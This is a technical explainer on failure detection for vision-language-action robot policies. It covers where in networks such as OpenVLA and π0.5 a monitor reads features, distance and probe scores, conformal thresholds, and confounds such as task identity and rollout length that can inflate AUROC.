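# How the choice of layer and feature extractor affects failure detection in learned robot policies

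## The parts of a robot policy and how a failure alarm is computed

A learned robot policy is a neural network that maps sensor readings, mostly camera images, to movement commands. Engineers usually train one by imitation. People steer a robot through a task many times, and training adjusts the network until its commands match theirs. The largest policies, called vision-language-action models (VLAs), start from a network already trained on images and text from the web, and they take a written instruction along with the camera images. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on failure detection for VLAs, reports success rates of 80–90% on tasks from a model's training and 30–60% on new ones.

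A failure monitor runs alongside the policy and raises an alarm when the current attempt, called a rollout, looks likely to fail. The robot can then stop, back up or call a person. Many monitors take their input from inside the policy. As the policy's network turns an image into an action, it computes millions of intermediate numbers, called features. The monitor copies some of these and reduces them to a single failure score. The monitor's designer has to choose which features to copy, and that choice may change how many failures the monitor catches and how often it interrupts a robot that was doing fine.

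### One camera frame through OpenVLA

OpenVLA is an open-source VLA with seven billion parameters. Its only inputs are one image of 224 by 224 pixels and one instruction, according to *OpenVLA* (2024). It receives no joint angles and has no memory of earlier frames.

The picture first goes through the visual encoder, which in OpenVLA consists of two pretrained image networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. DINOv2 is good at capturing spatial detail and SigLIP at recognizing what things are. Each network divides the picture into patches and returns one vector per patch, for a total of 256 according to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a follow-up on the same model. OpenVLA joins the two vectors for each patch end to end. A small network, the projector, then converts each of the 256 combined vectors to the format that a language model uses for words.

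The image patches enter the language-model backbone as tokens, together with the instruction. The backbone is Llama 2, with 32 transformer blocks and a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token (*ROCKET*, 2026). In each block, an attention step lets each token's vector take in information from other tokens' vectors, and a feed-forward step (an MLP, or multilayer perceptron) then transforms each vector on its own. OpenVLA's attention is causal, according to the model overview in *VLA-Trace* (2026), so a token can draw only on tokens before it. The action tokens come last, so they can draw on the whole image and the whole instruction.

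An OpenVLA action consists of seven numbers that describe how the gripper should move, turn, and open or close. The model outputs each number as a token, one after another. For each number, its developers divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentile of the training data into 256 bins and gave each bin a token, overwriting the 256 least used tokens in Llama's vocabulary. The action head is therefore just the language model's final layer, which turns a vector into token probabilities.

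A monitor could read any of this. The image patches alone amount to 256 × 32 × 4,096 numbers across the backbone, more than 33 million per step, so some selection is unavoidable, and papers select differently:

- *SAFE* takes the vectors of the generated action tokens after the last block, just before they become token probabilities.
- *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) takes a vector from each of the 32 blocks and by default averages them.
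- *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) goes inside a block and copies the widened vector in the middle of the feed-forward step. The recording code overwrites its copy each time the model produces another token, so what survives usually belongs to the last action token only.

All three could fairly call their input "OpenVLA features", though the numbers are quite different.

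### Policies with a separate action head

Newer VLAs tend to use a second network to generate the movement. In *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), the backbone is PaliGemma, a vision-language model of about two billion parameters, and the second network, called the action expert, is a smaller transformer of 300 million parameters. Both have 18 layers. The backbone takes in the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint state, which is written out as tokens. The action expert takes in random noise in the shape of a chunk of 50 future actions.

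The noise is the starting point for flow matching, a way of generating actions by repeated small corrections. Given the current noisy chunk $A^{\tau}$ and the observation $o$, the expert predicts a velocity $v$, the direction in which to push the chunk, and the program takes a short step that way:

$$A^{\tau+\Delta} = A^{\tau} + v(A^{\tau}, o, \tau)\,\Delta$$

When $\tau$ has gone from 0 to 1, the noise has become a usable movement.

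At every layer, the expert's action tokens attend to the backbone's tokens, but the backbone's tokens never attend to the expert's. *Shallow-π* (2026) explains that the robot can therefore run the backbone once per decision, store what the attention steps need from it, and reuse that at each correction. Backbone features depend on the observation and the text, while the expert's features also depend on the noise the program drew and how far the corrections have progressed, so the expert's features can differ between two readings of an identical scene.

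*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) deals with this by drawing one noise sample, reusing it for every observation, and reading the expert's last layer at $\tau = 0$. The chunk is pure noise at that point regardless of the scene, so the same sample is equally normal for every observation. A fixed half-corrected chunk would be more normal for some observations than for others, because it is already closer to one particular movement. For π0, the predecessor of π0.5, *SAFE* instead records the features for every action in the chunk at every correction step and pools them afterwards.

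Comparing the two models can be misleading because they take in the joint state at different points. In *π0* (2024), it goes in with the action tokens and so passes through the action expert's weights, whereas in π0.5 it goes into the backbone. A monitor on the backbone therefore has direct access to the arm's position in π0.5, but in π0 it has only what the cameras show of it.

*X-VLA* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the encoder of Florence-Large, another vision-language model, to process the main camera view and the instruction. The wrist camera's image goes through only the vision part, so it isn't combined with the instruction at this stage. A 24-layer transformer then produces the actions from the finished image and text outputs, the joint state, the noisy actions and some learned vectors that represent the type of robot. Unlike the action expert in π0.5, this transformer has no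 access to the encoder's middle layers, which is one reason the best depth for a monitor might differ between the two policies. Attention in X-VLA's action transformer runs in both directions, so the image tokens also pick up some of the noise there.

Many failure detectors were developed for much smaller policies that do one task and take no instruction. For *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained several such policies. A ResNet, a standard image network, turns the camera images into a short vector, and the policy appends the robot's state. For a simulated task of putting a square nut on a rod, the resulting vector has 274 numbers. A second network, a UNet, refines noise into a chunk of actions by flow matching or the closely related diffusion method. Everything about the scene that can influence the action must pass through those 274 numbers,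 so choosing a feature source is far easier than in a VLA.

| Policy | Where joint state enters | Where sampled noise enters | Where a monitor can read features |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Nowhere | Nowhere, if it always picks the likeliest token | DINOv2 and SigLIP patch vectors; projector output; any of 32 backbone blocks |
| π0.5 | Backbone | Action expert | Visual encoder; any of 18 backbone layers; any of 18 action-expert layers, at each correction step |
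| X-VLA | Action transformer | Action transformer | Vision encoder (both cameras); Florence encoder (main camera and instruction); any of 24 action-transformer layers |
| Small diffusion policy | Joined to the image features | UNet | ResNet output; joined observation vector; UNet layers |

A monitor can also run its own image network, such as the public version of DINOv2 or CLIP, on the camera frames instead of using the policy's internal activations. The public DINOv2 differs from the one inside OpenVLA because OpenVLA's training changed the weights of its copy. Such changes can affect performance. In fine-tuning tests on a real arm, using a variant with SigLIP as its only encoder, *OpenVLA* reports 69.7% success when all weights were trained and 47.0% when the visual encoder was frozen.

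### Turning features into a failure score

Most scores need one vector per step, but a VLA produces many, so pooling reduces them to one. *SAFE* tries four pooling methods: taking the first token's vector, taking the last token's, averaging all of them, and joining the first and last together. It keeps whichever works best on held-out rollouts of the tasks it trained on.

The oldest family of scores measures how far the current vector lies from vectors recorded when things went well. The **Mahalanobis distance** summarises those recorded vectors by their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and for a new vector $x$ computes

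$$d^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu).$$

The inverse covariance scales each deviation by the feature's usual spread. If a feature normally varies by 0.1, a shift of 0.5 adds 25 to the score (ignoring correlations), while the same shift in a feature that varies by 1 adds only 0.25. Seligmann and colleagues keep a separate mean and covariance for each action position in the chunk and use the largest distance, so one odd position is enough to raise the alarm.

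For **nearest-neighbour distance**, the monitor stores the recorded vectors themselves instead of a summary, and averages the distance from the new vector to its $k$ closest. PCA-kmeans, a related method that needs less computation, compresses the stored vectors, groups them into clusters (64 in the tests by Xu and colleagues) and measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre. Neither method needs failed rollouts, but the distance scores in *SAFE* do use them, subtracting the distance to failed examples from the distance to successful ones. A "distance" result in *SAFE* therefore describes a different kind of monitor from one in *VLA-FAIL*.

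Two further scores are based on the errors of a network trained on successful data. **Random network distillation** (RND) trains a network to copy the outputs of another network, whose weights are random and fixed. The copying error is small near the training data and large elsewhere, so the squared error serves as the score.

**logpZO**, which Xu and colleagues introduced, uses flow matching in the other direction, from observations to noise. A network $f$ learns to predict $Z - O$, the step from an observation vector $O$ to a random noise vector $Z$, from points along the line between them. For a new observation, the monitor takes the whole predicted step at once, $\hat Z = O + f(O, 0)$, and uses the squared length $\lVert \hat Z \rVert^2$ as the score. They reason that a familiar observation lands where ordinary Gaussian noise would, while a strange one lands further out, where the density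 is low. However, if $Z$ is independent of $O$, a perfectly trained $f$ would give $\hat Z = 0$ for every familiar observation, because the best single guess for zero-mean noise is zero. The score may therefore be more like RND than its name suggests, since both grow on inputs outside a network's training range.

A **trained probe** is a small classifier that learns from both successful and failed rollouts. *SAFE* needs only one label per rollout, not the time when things went wrong. One version of its probe is a two-layer network that gives each step a score between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores over time. The other is an LSTM, a small network with memory, which outputs a new score between 0 and 1 at each step. Unlike a plain distance, a probe can learn to ignore differences unrelated to failure. However, someone has to collect failed rollouts to train it, and later failures may not resemble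 them.

### From score to alarm

Using a score to decide when to stop the robot requires a threshold. Xu and colleagues, Seligmann and colleagues, and *SAFE* all set it with conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines this as a technique for quantifying a model's uncertainty with no assumptions about the model and minimal assumptions about the data. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), Vovk and collaborators developed it over decades.

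The simplest form takes a few lines. Suppose an engineer has 50 successful rollouts that played no part in training the score, and accepts false alarms in at most 10% of successes. The engineer notes the highest score in each rollout and sorts the 50 maxima from low to high. The threshold is the 46th, because (50 + 1) × 0.9 = 45.9, rounded up. Say the 45th to 50th maxima are 3.9, 4.2, 4.4, 4.9, 5.3 and 6.8. Then the threshold is 4.2. Here are two new rollouts, with invented scores:

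| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout A | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Rollout B | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 5.7 |

Rollout A's score stays under 4.2 despite a wobble at step 4, so the robot continues. Rollout B's score passes 4.2 at step 6, which sets off the alarm.

The 46th value meets the target if a new successful rollout resembles the 50 old ones, because the new rollout's maximum is then equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined order. It exceeds the 46th old value only if it falls in one of the top five places, so the chance of a false alarm is 5 in 51, or 9.8%. With the 45th value as the threshold, the chance would be 6 in 51, or about 11.8%, which is over the target.

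The 10% guarantee on false alarms depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs. It no longer holds if the lighting changes or the robot starts a task that was not among the 50. The guarantee also doesn't cover how many failures the alarm catches. A score made of random numbers would satisfy it and catch about one failure in ten. The alarm's ability to detect failures therefore depends on the score, and so on the features used to compute it.

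*SAFE*, like Xu and colleagues, uses a threshold that varies over time. Both compute the average score of successful rollouts at each step and set the threshold some distance above it. This suits scores that normally climb during a task, such as those from the probe that adds up its values. Seligmann and colleagues prefer a constant threshold because some of their tasks vary a lot in length, so step 200 can be the end of one rollout and the middle of another.

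### Measuring the alarm

Suppose a test set has 50 failed and 50 successful rollouts, and the monitor raises an alarm in 40 of the failures and 6 of the successes. The detection rate (true-positive rate) is 80% and the false-alarm rate (false-positive rate) is 12%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successes without an alarm, here (80 + 88) / 2 = 84%. A monitor that always or never raises an alarm gets 50%, no matter how rare failures are.

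All of these depend on the threshold, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. *SAFE* computes it from each rollout's highest score, because a single step over the threshold sets off the alarm. A high AUROC shows that a good threshold exists, but the threshold chosen from the calibration rollouts may still be a poor one.

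An alarm that sounds after the cup has hit the floor is of little use, so some evaluations also measure timing. *SAFE* reports how far into a failed rollout the alarm first sounds, on average, as a fraction of the rollout's length, and counts a missed failure as 1. Seligmann and colleagues propose a threshold-free measure that combines detection time with recall (the detection rate) and precision (the share of alarms that were right). Precision depends on how common failures are in the test set, so it is not comparable across policies with different success rates.

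Much of the evidence comes from one simulated benchmark, LIBERO-10. It has ten long tasks with varied objects, layouts and instructions, and *SAFE* runs 50 rollouts of each. OpenVLA succeeds in 53.7% of them, π0 in 85.2%, and π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that writes its actions as tokens, in 60.2%. In each run of the experiment, three tasks are picked at random as unseen, and the monitor neither trains nor calibrates on them. The unseen test therefore has 150 rollouts. At π0's average success rate, only about 22 of those would be failures, so a few unusual rollouts could noticeably shift a result.

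In LIBERO-10, the simulator ends a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed rollout runs until the time limit, so failures always last longest. A score that only counted steps would separate successes from failures perfectly without using any features. To prevent this, *SAFE* cuts all rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest before computing the AUROC.

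## What theory predicts about depth and task training

Seligmann and colleagues take their features from the end of the policy's network. They justify this with work on image classifiers, where the values just before the output indicate unfamiliar inputs well. But a robot policy is not a classifier, and an unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to a failure. There are theoretical reasons to expect late, task-trained features to work better in a monitor, and others to expect them to miss failures.

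### Ignoring what does not affect the action

Suppose a policy learns a task by copying a person's movements. The colour of the wall didn't affect those movements, so information about it doesn't help the policy. A general-purpose encoder such as DINOv2 has to serve uses its developers can't foresee, and wall colour matters for some of those uses. Repainting the wall should therefore disturb a monitor on DINOv2 more than one on the policy's own late features.

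Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, give this argument a precise form. They use mutual information, $I(a;b)$, which is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Let $x$ be the image, $y$ the correct action and $z$ the features at some layer. A nuisance $n$ is anything that affects the image but reveals nothing about $y$. The features are "sufficient" if they reveal as much about $y$ as the image does. For sufficient features,

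$$I(z;n) \le I(z;x) - I(x;y).$$

Suppose the features carry 10 bits of information about the image, and the action depends on 3 of them. Then at most 7 bits can be about the wall. If a later layer carries only 4 bits, including the 3 that matter, at most 1 can be about the wall. A layer whose only input is the previous layer can't recover information about the image that was already lost. Achille and Soatto therefore conclude that the last layer is the least sensitive to nuisances such as the wall, provided it keeps all the information needed for the task. *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017) applies the same reasoning to control. However, the last layer may be no less sensitive than earlier ones, because a layer that only rearranges its input loses no information.

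The result requires the last layer to be sufficient, so it may not apply to some of the failures a monitor needs to detect. When a policy fails because it has misread the scene, that layer may well lack the information needed to choose the right action.

Nuisances that never varied in the demonstrations are also a problem. If every demonstration took place in front of the same white wall, the wall's colour carries zero bits and every layer is trivially invariant to it, so we can't infer from that invariance what happens in front of a green wall.

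In *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks*, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) found that training for the task was not enough to make a policy ignore the background. They trained a simulated robot to catch a ball using camera images, always with a red brick wall in the background. A policy trained only to minimize the task's cost ended up 8.5 cm from the ball on average. With six new walls, its average miss was 0.8 to 2.1 metres, and it performed well only with a seventh, which was also reddish. They then trained a second policy with a penalty on how much information its features carried. It was less accurate with the original wall (18 cm) but more accurate with all six difficult ones. The average miss fell from 1.39 to 0.26 metres with one of them, but was still 1.2 metres with another.

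VLAs learn from far more varied images than this small network did, and their behaviour changes less when the background or lighting changes. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a benchmark that adds controlled changes to the LIBERO tasks, found that new backgrounds had relatively little effect on success, and that several models lost only about 10 percentage points under changed lighting. Models without a wrist camera were much more vulnerable to lighting. But masking the background lowered the average success of every model in *VLA-Trace*, so policies evidently use some of the scene's layout, including what is behind the target object.

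A policy's features can change even when its behaviour stays the same. In the VLAs that Seligmann and colleagues study, a final linear layer converts each feature vector to an output for one action. If the vector has 1,000 numbers and the output has 7, the features can move in at least 993 independent directions without changing the output. New lighting could move them far in those directions, which would raise a distance score without changing the robot's actions. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) proposes training VLAs explicitly to keep their actions the same when distractors or table textures change, and to change them when the target object moves. This defines robustness by actions, so a policy could satisfy it even if its features still changed with the table texture.

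The claim about generic encoders also needs qualifying, because an encoder can carry less information about lighting without any training on the robot's task. In *JEPA-VLA*, Miao, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to estimate lighting and background from the frozen features of three encoders. The estimates were worse from V-JEPA 2, which learns from internet video by predicting the features of hidden patches, than from DINOv2 and SigLIP. But V-JEPA 2 gave the best estimates of the state of the arm and the relevant objects. Miao and colleagues also note that DINO-style training encourages similar features for different crops of an image. This may make the encoder less sensitive to where objects are, which would be useful information for monitoring a gripper.

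If the invariance argument is right, benign changes of kinds present in the training data should raise scores less at late policy layers than at early ones or in DINOv2. The argument gives no reason to expect late layers to have this advantage for kinds of change absent from the training data.

### Later layers can make information easier to read

A second argument sets a limit on what depth can do. Let $F$ stand for whether the rollout will fail. If layer 20 works only from the output of layer 10, the data-processing inequality states that

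$$I(F; z_{20}) \le I(F; z_{10}).$$

*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) explains that processing can reduce noise or make a calculation feasible, but can't create information. Layer 20 therefore never holds more information about a coming failure than layer 10 does.

Layer 20 may still be the better place for a monitor. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. In principle it contains everything that the decrypted text does, but a reader without the computing power to break the code gets nothing from it. They define usable information relative to a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors:

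$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X).$$

Each $H_{\mathcal V}$ is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the family can reach, first without $X$ and then with it. Unlike mutual information, the difference between the two can increase from one layer to the next. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that this doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, because later features only make existing information more usable.

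Suppose a robot's grasp fails whenever the gripper closes more than 3 cm to the left or right of the cup, and an early layer contains the gripper's position $g$ and the cup's position $c$. A linear probe on that layer compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, so it can flag misses on the left or misses on the right, but it can't flag both without also flagging good grasps. If a later layer computes $|g-c|$, a linear probe there can catch every miss with one threshold. A probe with a hidden layer could do the same using the early features.

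Differences between layers should therefore shrink as the probe becomes more flexible, given enough rollouts to train it. But monitors often have only a few dozen failures to learn from, and a flexible probe can easily overfit so little data. In practice, late features might detect failures better only because a simple probe can use them.

Pooling is also a form of processing, and it can discard a lot of information. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Right Future for Action*, used linear models to predict a robot's next 32 actions from frozen image features. They measured the fit by $R^2$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. With pooled features, V-JEPA 2 reached 0.432, DINOv2 0.410, and VGGT, an encoder trained on geometry, 0.270. When the linear model received V-JEPA 2's features from all 128 image locations separately, the fit rose to 0.591, and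 the eight most informative locations alone gave 0.551. Pooling reduced the fit far more than switching from V-JEPA 2 to DINOv2 did. These models predicted actions rather than failures, but averaging over all image patches could similarly weaken a failure monitor.

The inequality holds only if no new information enters between the two layers, but in a VLA the backbone receives inputs that the visual encoder doesn't. OpenVLA's visual encoder never receives the instruction, so a probe on it can't detect that the robot is reaching for the red mug when it was told to fetch the blue one. In π0.5 the backbone also receives the joint state, which may show that the arm is near its limit when the camera images don't. If a probe on the backbone detects failures better than one on the visual encoder, the reason may be these extra inputs rather than depth.

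It's unclear how much the instruction adds in practice. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that π0.5's internal representations stayed stable when the researchers altered or removed the instruction. Grant and colleagues (2026) similarly found that fine-tuned VLAs work almost entirely from vision.

The noise in a flow-matching policy is another input that the action expert receives and the backbone doesn't, so only the action expert's features can reveal a noise sample that leads to a bad action. A monitor that always uses the same noise sample gets steadier features but loses this information.

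Even within the backbone, a single token's vector can gain information with depth. The vector for OpenVLA's last action token initially encodes little more than the token's identity and position, and attention then adds information from the image tokens. The inequality allows this because it applies to all of a layer's token vectors together. Most monitors use only one vector or an average.

If this argument is right, performance should jump where new inputs enter. Elsewhere, it should change more with depth for simple probes than for flexible ones.

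### Losing the signs of a new situation

Suppose a policy that has learned to pick up ceramic mugs encounters a paper cup. Both are roughly cylinders that the gripper should close around, so the last layer may produce the same features for both. If so, the policy closes the gripper as it would on a mug and crushes the cup, and a distance score at the last layer is no higher than it would be for a mug. The features at an earlier layer might still have differed.

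The invariance argument and this objection describe the same process, in which information can disappear on the way to the last layer. Losing information about a repainted wall prevents a false alarm, but losing information about a paper cup hides a failure. Achille and Soatto's result concerns the information needed to choose an action, which may differ from the information a monitor needs to detect failure. Imitation data also consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so training does little to make the network keep information that separates success from failure.

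Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, show how much information outside the task can matter. They took a network trained to sort photos into ten classes and tested whether its final features could separate those photos from pictures of house numbers. They split the 512 feature directions into the nine with the most variance and the remaining 503:

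| Final-layer features used | Accuracy at the ten-class task | AUROC for detecting house numbers (Mahalanobis) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 directions with most variance | 94.1% | 0.881 |
| Other 503 directions | 20.5% | 0.941 |
| All 512 | 94.1% | 0.939 |

The directions that were nearly useless for the task were the best at detecting unfamiliar pictures. The network had therefore kept information the task didn't require, even at the last layer, so we can't assume that late features lose all signs of novelty. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, compared many pretrained image networks and found that good detection required only a few high-variance directions in some networks but most of the directions in others. Fine-tuning could change the results sharply.

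The failures most at risk of being missed are those in which the policy confidently does something familiar that doesn't fit the situation. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction. If late layers do lose information about novelty, distance scores computed from them should produce fewer false alarms but also miss more of these failures. A middle layer might then be the best compromise. A monitor that uses an external encoder could catch some of these failures, but only if the scene looks unusual.

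### The same layer under different distance scores

Whether a task-trained layer helps also depends on how the monitor measures distance. Suppose a generic encoder has two features, one for lighting and one for something relevant to the task, such as the gap between gripper and cup. In successful rollouts, the lighting feature has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the task feature has a standard deviation of 1. In one later rollout, someone switches on a lamp, which shifts the lighting feature by 0.5 and does no harm. In another, a failure shifts the task feature by 3.

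With squared Mahalanobis distance, the lamp scores $(0.5/0.1)^2 = 25$ and the failure scores $(3/1)^2 = 9$. Any threshold low enough to catch the failure also produces a false alarm for the lamp.

Now suppose a task-trained layer shrinks the lighting feature a hundredfold. The lamp shifts it by only 0.005, but its usual spread has also shrunk to 0.001, so the score is still $(0.005/0.001)^2 = 25$, even though the policy has almost stopped responding to lighting. In general, plain Mahalanobis distance stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of the features, because the covariance matrix changes along with them.

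Seligmann and colleagues add a small constant to every variance to keep the calculation numerically stable. A constant of 0.0001 raises the lighting variance in the task-trained layer from 0.000001 to 0.000101, and the lamp's score drops to about 0.25, while the failure still scores 9. The constant has little effect in the generic encoder, where the lighting variance is already 0.01.

| Score | Generic encoder: lamp | Generic encoder: failure | Task-trained layer: lamp | Task-trained layer: failure |
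|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Mahalanobis | 25 | 9 | 25 | 9 |
| Squared Mahalanobis, 0.0001 added to variances | 24.8 | 9.0 | 0.25 | 9.0 |
| Squared Euclidean | 0.25 | 9 | 0.000025 | 9 |

The constant's effect depends on the scale of the features, so a constant that suits one layer can be too large for another. If the layer had shrunk the task feature a hundredfold as well, the same constant would have halved the failure's score to 4.5.

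Euclidean distance, which ignores the usual spread, scores the failure above the lamp even in the generic encoder, but only because lighting is a small feature there. If that feature were 20 times larger, the lamp would shift it by 10, giving a squared distance of 100 against 9 for the failure. The hundredfold shrinkage in the task-trained layer would then reduce the lamp's squared distance to 0.01, so whether Euclidean distance ranks the two correctly could depend on using that layer.

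Cosine distance compares only the directions of two vectors from the origin, so it also depends on where the normal features lie. Suppose they centre on 4 for the task feature and 0 for lighting. The failure moves the task feature from 4 to 7, which lengthens the vector without turning it, so the cosine distance is zero. The lamp turns the vector slightly, which gives a distance of about 0.008. With thousands of features, a failure is unlikely to lie exactly along the average vector. Cosine distance then behaves much like Euclidean distance between vectors scaled to the same length, and it also works better when a layer shrinks the lighting feature. Janiak and colleagues tested a similar rescaling before computing Mahalanobis distance and found that the best amount of rescaling depended heavily on the model and the data.

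Comparing layers using plain Mahalanobis distance could therefore show no benefit from task training even when the policy has learned to ignore lighting, while Euclidean or regularized Mahalanobis distance could show a large benefit from the same features.

### Alarms based on lost performance

All of these distances measure novelty, but the operator cares about whether the robot will fail. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) instead defines new conditions as out of distribution only if the policy's expected cost is higher there than in training. A repainted wall, however different it looks, doesn't count if it leaves the success rate unchanged.

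Their method doesn't use features at all. They first train the policy in a way that yields an upper limit $\bar C$ on its expected cost, using PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds performance on new cases from performance on the training cases. The robot then tries the task $n$ times in the new conditions. If its average cost $C'$ is above the limit, the probability of a result at least this bad without a real decline is at most

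$$\exp\!\left(-2n\,(C'-\bar C)^2\right).$$

For a policy that grasped mugs, the limit on the failure rate was 0.1 with 99% confidence. If it then attempts four bowls and drops three, its failure rate is 0.75, and the formula gives $\exp(-2 \times 4 \times 0.65^2) \approx 0.034$, which is below the usual 0.05 cutoff. In the experiments, the method detected the switch from mugs to bowls after four attempts in simulation and three on a real arm.

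Farid and colleagues also tested a simulated drone that picks manoeuvres to avoid obstacles. They changed the number and arrangement of obstacles in a way that left the expected cost almost the same, then compared their performance-based test with two standard novelty detectors. One detector used the highest probability that the policy's network gave to any manoeuvre, and it flagged 100% of the test sets. The other used the same output before its conversion to probabilities and flagged 98.6%. The performance-based test flagged 0.1%. Both detectors used the network's final output, the deepest and most task-trained signal available, yet they flagged a harmless change. Poor thresholds may explain part of this, because the detectors also raised too many alarms in the original training conditions.

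The real drone's policy received only a depth image, which does not show wind. By the data-processing inequality, no layer computed from that image alone could reveal the wind. The performance-based test did detect the strongest wind, at about 5 metres per second, because the drone flew closer to obstacles.

This method can't replace a monitor that works during a rollout. It needs the costs of several finished attempts, so the robot may have to fail before the alarm sounds. It also detects only a decline in average performance, not which attempts will fail. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs in future. A probe trained on successful and failed rollouts comes close to this because it learns from outcomes. It should react less to benign changes than a distance score does, provided its training rollouts include such changes in both successes and failures. If the changes appear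 mainly in the failures, the probe may learn to recognize the change itself. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* raises this risk about its own probes, which learned from partly blocked camera images.

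## What a fair comparison of feature sources must control

Theory doesn't settle which features a monitor should use, so researchers have to compare them experimentally. If a monitor on layer 20 beats one on layer 10 by five points, depth is only one possible reason. Layer 20's features may just make it easier to identify which task the robot is doing, or the test may be too small to tell the two layers apart. These errors can easily be larger than the real differences between layers.

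### Recognizing the task instead of the failure

OpenVLA's success rate varies widely by task. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) ran the model 50 times on each LIBERO-10 task. It succeeded in 80% of attempts to put a book in a caddy and 12% of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove.

A monitor could output 1 if there are moka pots in the picture and 0 if there aren't. Its score would never change during a rollout, so it would give no information about how the attempt is going.

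| Task | Score | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book in caddy | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Moka pots on stove | 1 | 44 | 6 |

To get the AUROC, we compare each of the 54 failures with each of the 46 successes, which makes 2,484 pairs. The failure has the higher score in 44 × 40 = 1,760 of them. The scores tie in 44 × 6 + 10 × 40 = 664 pairs, and each tie counts as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1760 + 332}{2484} \approx 0.84.$$

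A score equal to each task's failure rate would get 0.70 over all ten tasks. The problem is worse for π0-FAST. In *EgoOddball*, an audit of failure detectors, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a task-only score that reached 0.843 across the ten tasks in the π0-FAST rollouts released with *SAFE*.

This matters for comparing layers because some layers may represent the scene more clearly than others. A probe on such a layer can learn that moka pots usually mean failure, and it will score well without tracking the attempt. Testing on unseen tasks only partly solves this, because LIBERO-10 has another moka pot task, in which OpenVLA succeeds 62% of the time. A probe that learned to associate moka pots with failure from the task with 12% success would give the easier task failure scores that are too high. With only three unseen tasks, whether such associations raise or lower the result is largely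 luck.

The remedy is to compare failures only with successes from the same task, then average the AUROC over tasks. The moka-pot monitor then scores exactly 0.5 in each task. This method needs enough successes and failures in each task. Li and colleagues require at least five of each, which leaves seven of the ten tasks for π0-FAST.

Another option is to collect equally many successes and failures for every task, as *SAFE* does on a real robot with 30 of each. A score that depends only on the task then gets an AUROC of 0.5 even when all tasks are pooled. But pooling can still understate how well a monitor works within each task. Suppose a layer ranks every failure above every success within each of two balanced tasks, but all its scores are higher in task B than in task A. Every failure in A then scores below every success in B. These make up a quarter of all failure-success pairs, so the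 pooled AUROC is 0.75, although the AUROC within each task is 1. The pooled figure is still worth reporting next to the within-task one, because an operator who needs one threshold for both tasks would have trouble using this layer.

Image changes can mislead in the same way as task differences. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, a black rectangle over part of the image cut the number of successes from 57 to 17 out of 100. Across all 200 rollouts, a score that only detected the rectangle would get an AUROC of 0.71 for predicting failure. A fair comparison therefore has to stay within one image condition as well as one task.

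### Rollout length

Failed LIBERO rollouts always last longest, so a clock alone could pick them out. Other scores can profit from length too.

When failures last longer than successes, even a score that is pure noise, drawn independently at each step, tends to reach a higher maximum in failures. In the π0-FAST rollouts from *SAFE*, a failure lasts 104 steps. If a success lasts 60, the highest of all 164 values is equally likely to fall on any step, so the failure has the higher maximum with probability 104/164, or 0.63. A score that adds up over time favors failures even more. A trained probe can also learn to associate late steps with failure, because almost all the late steps in its training data come from failures.

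Li and colleagues measured how differences in rollout length affect a simple score from the π0-FAST rollouts, the improbability of the least likely action token. The score's AUROC was 0.88 on full rollouts and 0.63 after they removed the difference in length. The AUROC within each task averaged 0.58 across the seven tasks that had enough successes and failures.

Stopping rollouts at success can make a detector that uses only elapsed time look accurate. In a test with 816 new rollouts of one fixed policy, GR00T N1.7, such a detector had a balanced accuracy of 50% when every rollout ran for the same time and 96.5% when rollouts stopped at success.

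How much length could contribute is easy to work out before testing any monitor. A clock that alarms at step $\tau$ catches every failure still running then, and raises a false alarm in every success still running. Its best possible balanced accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + D),$$

where $D$ is the largest gap, at any step, between the share of successes that have ended and the share of failures that have ended. If 90% of successes but only 10% of failures have ended by step 60, then $D$ is 0.8 and the clock reaches 90%. Li and colleagues found that this ceiling was at least 76% in 21 of 25 released sets of rollouts.

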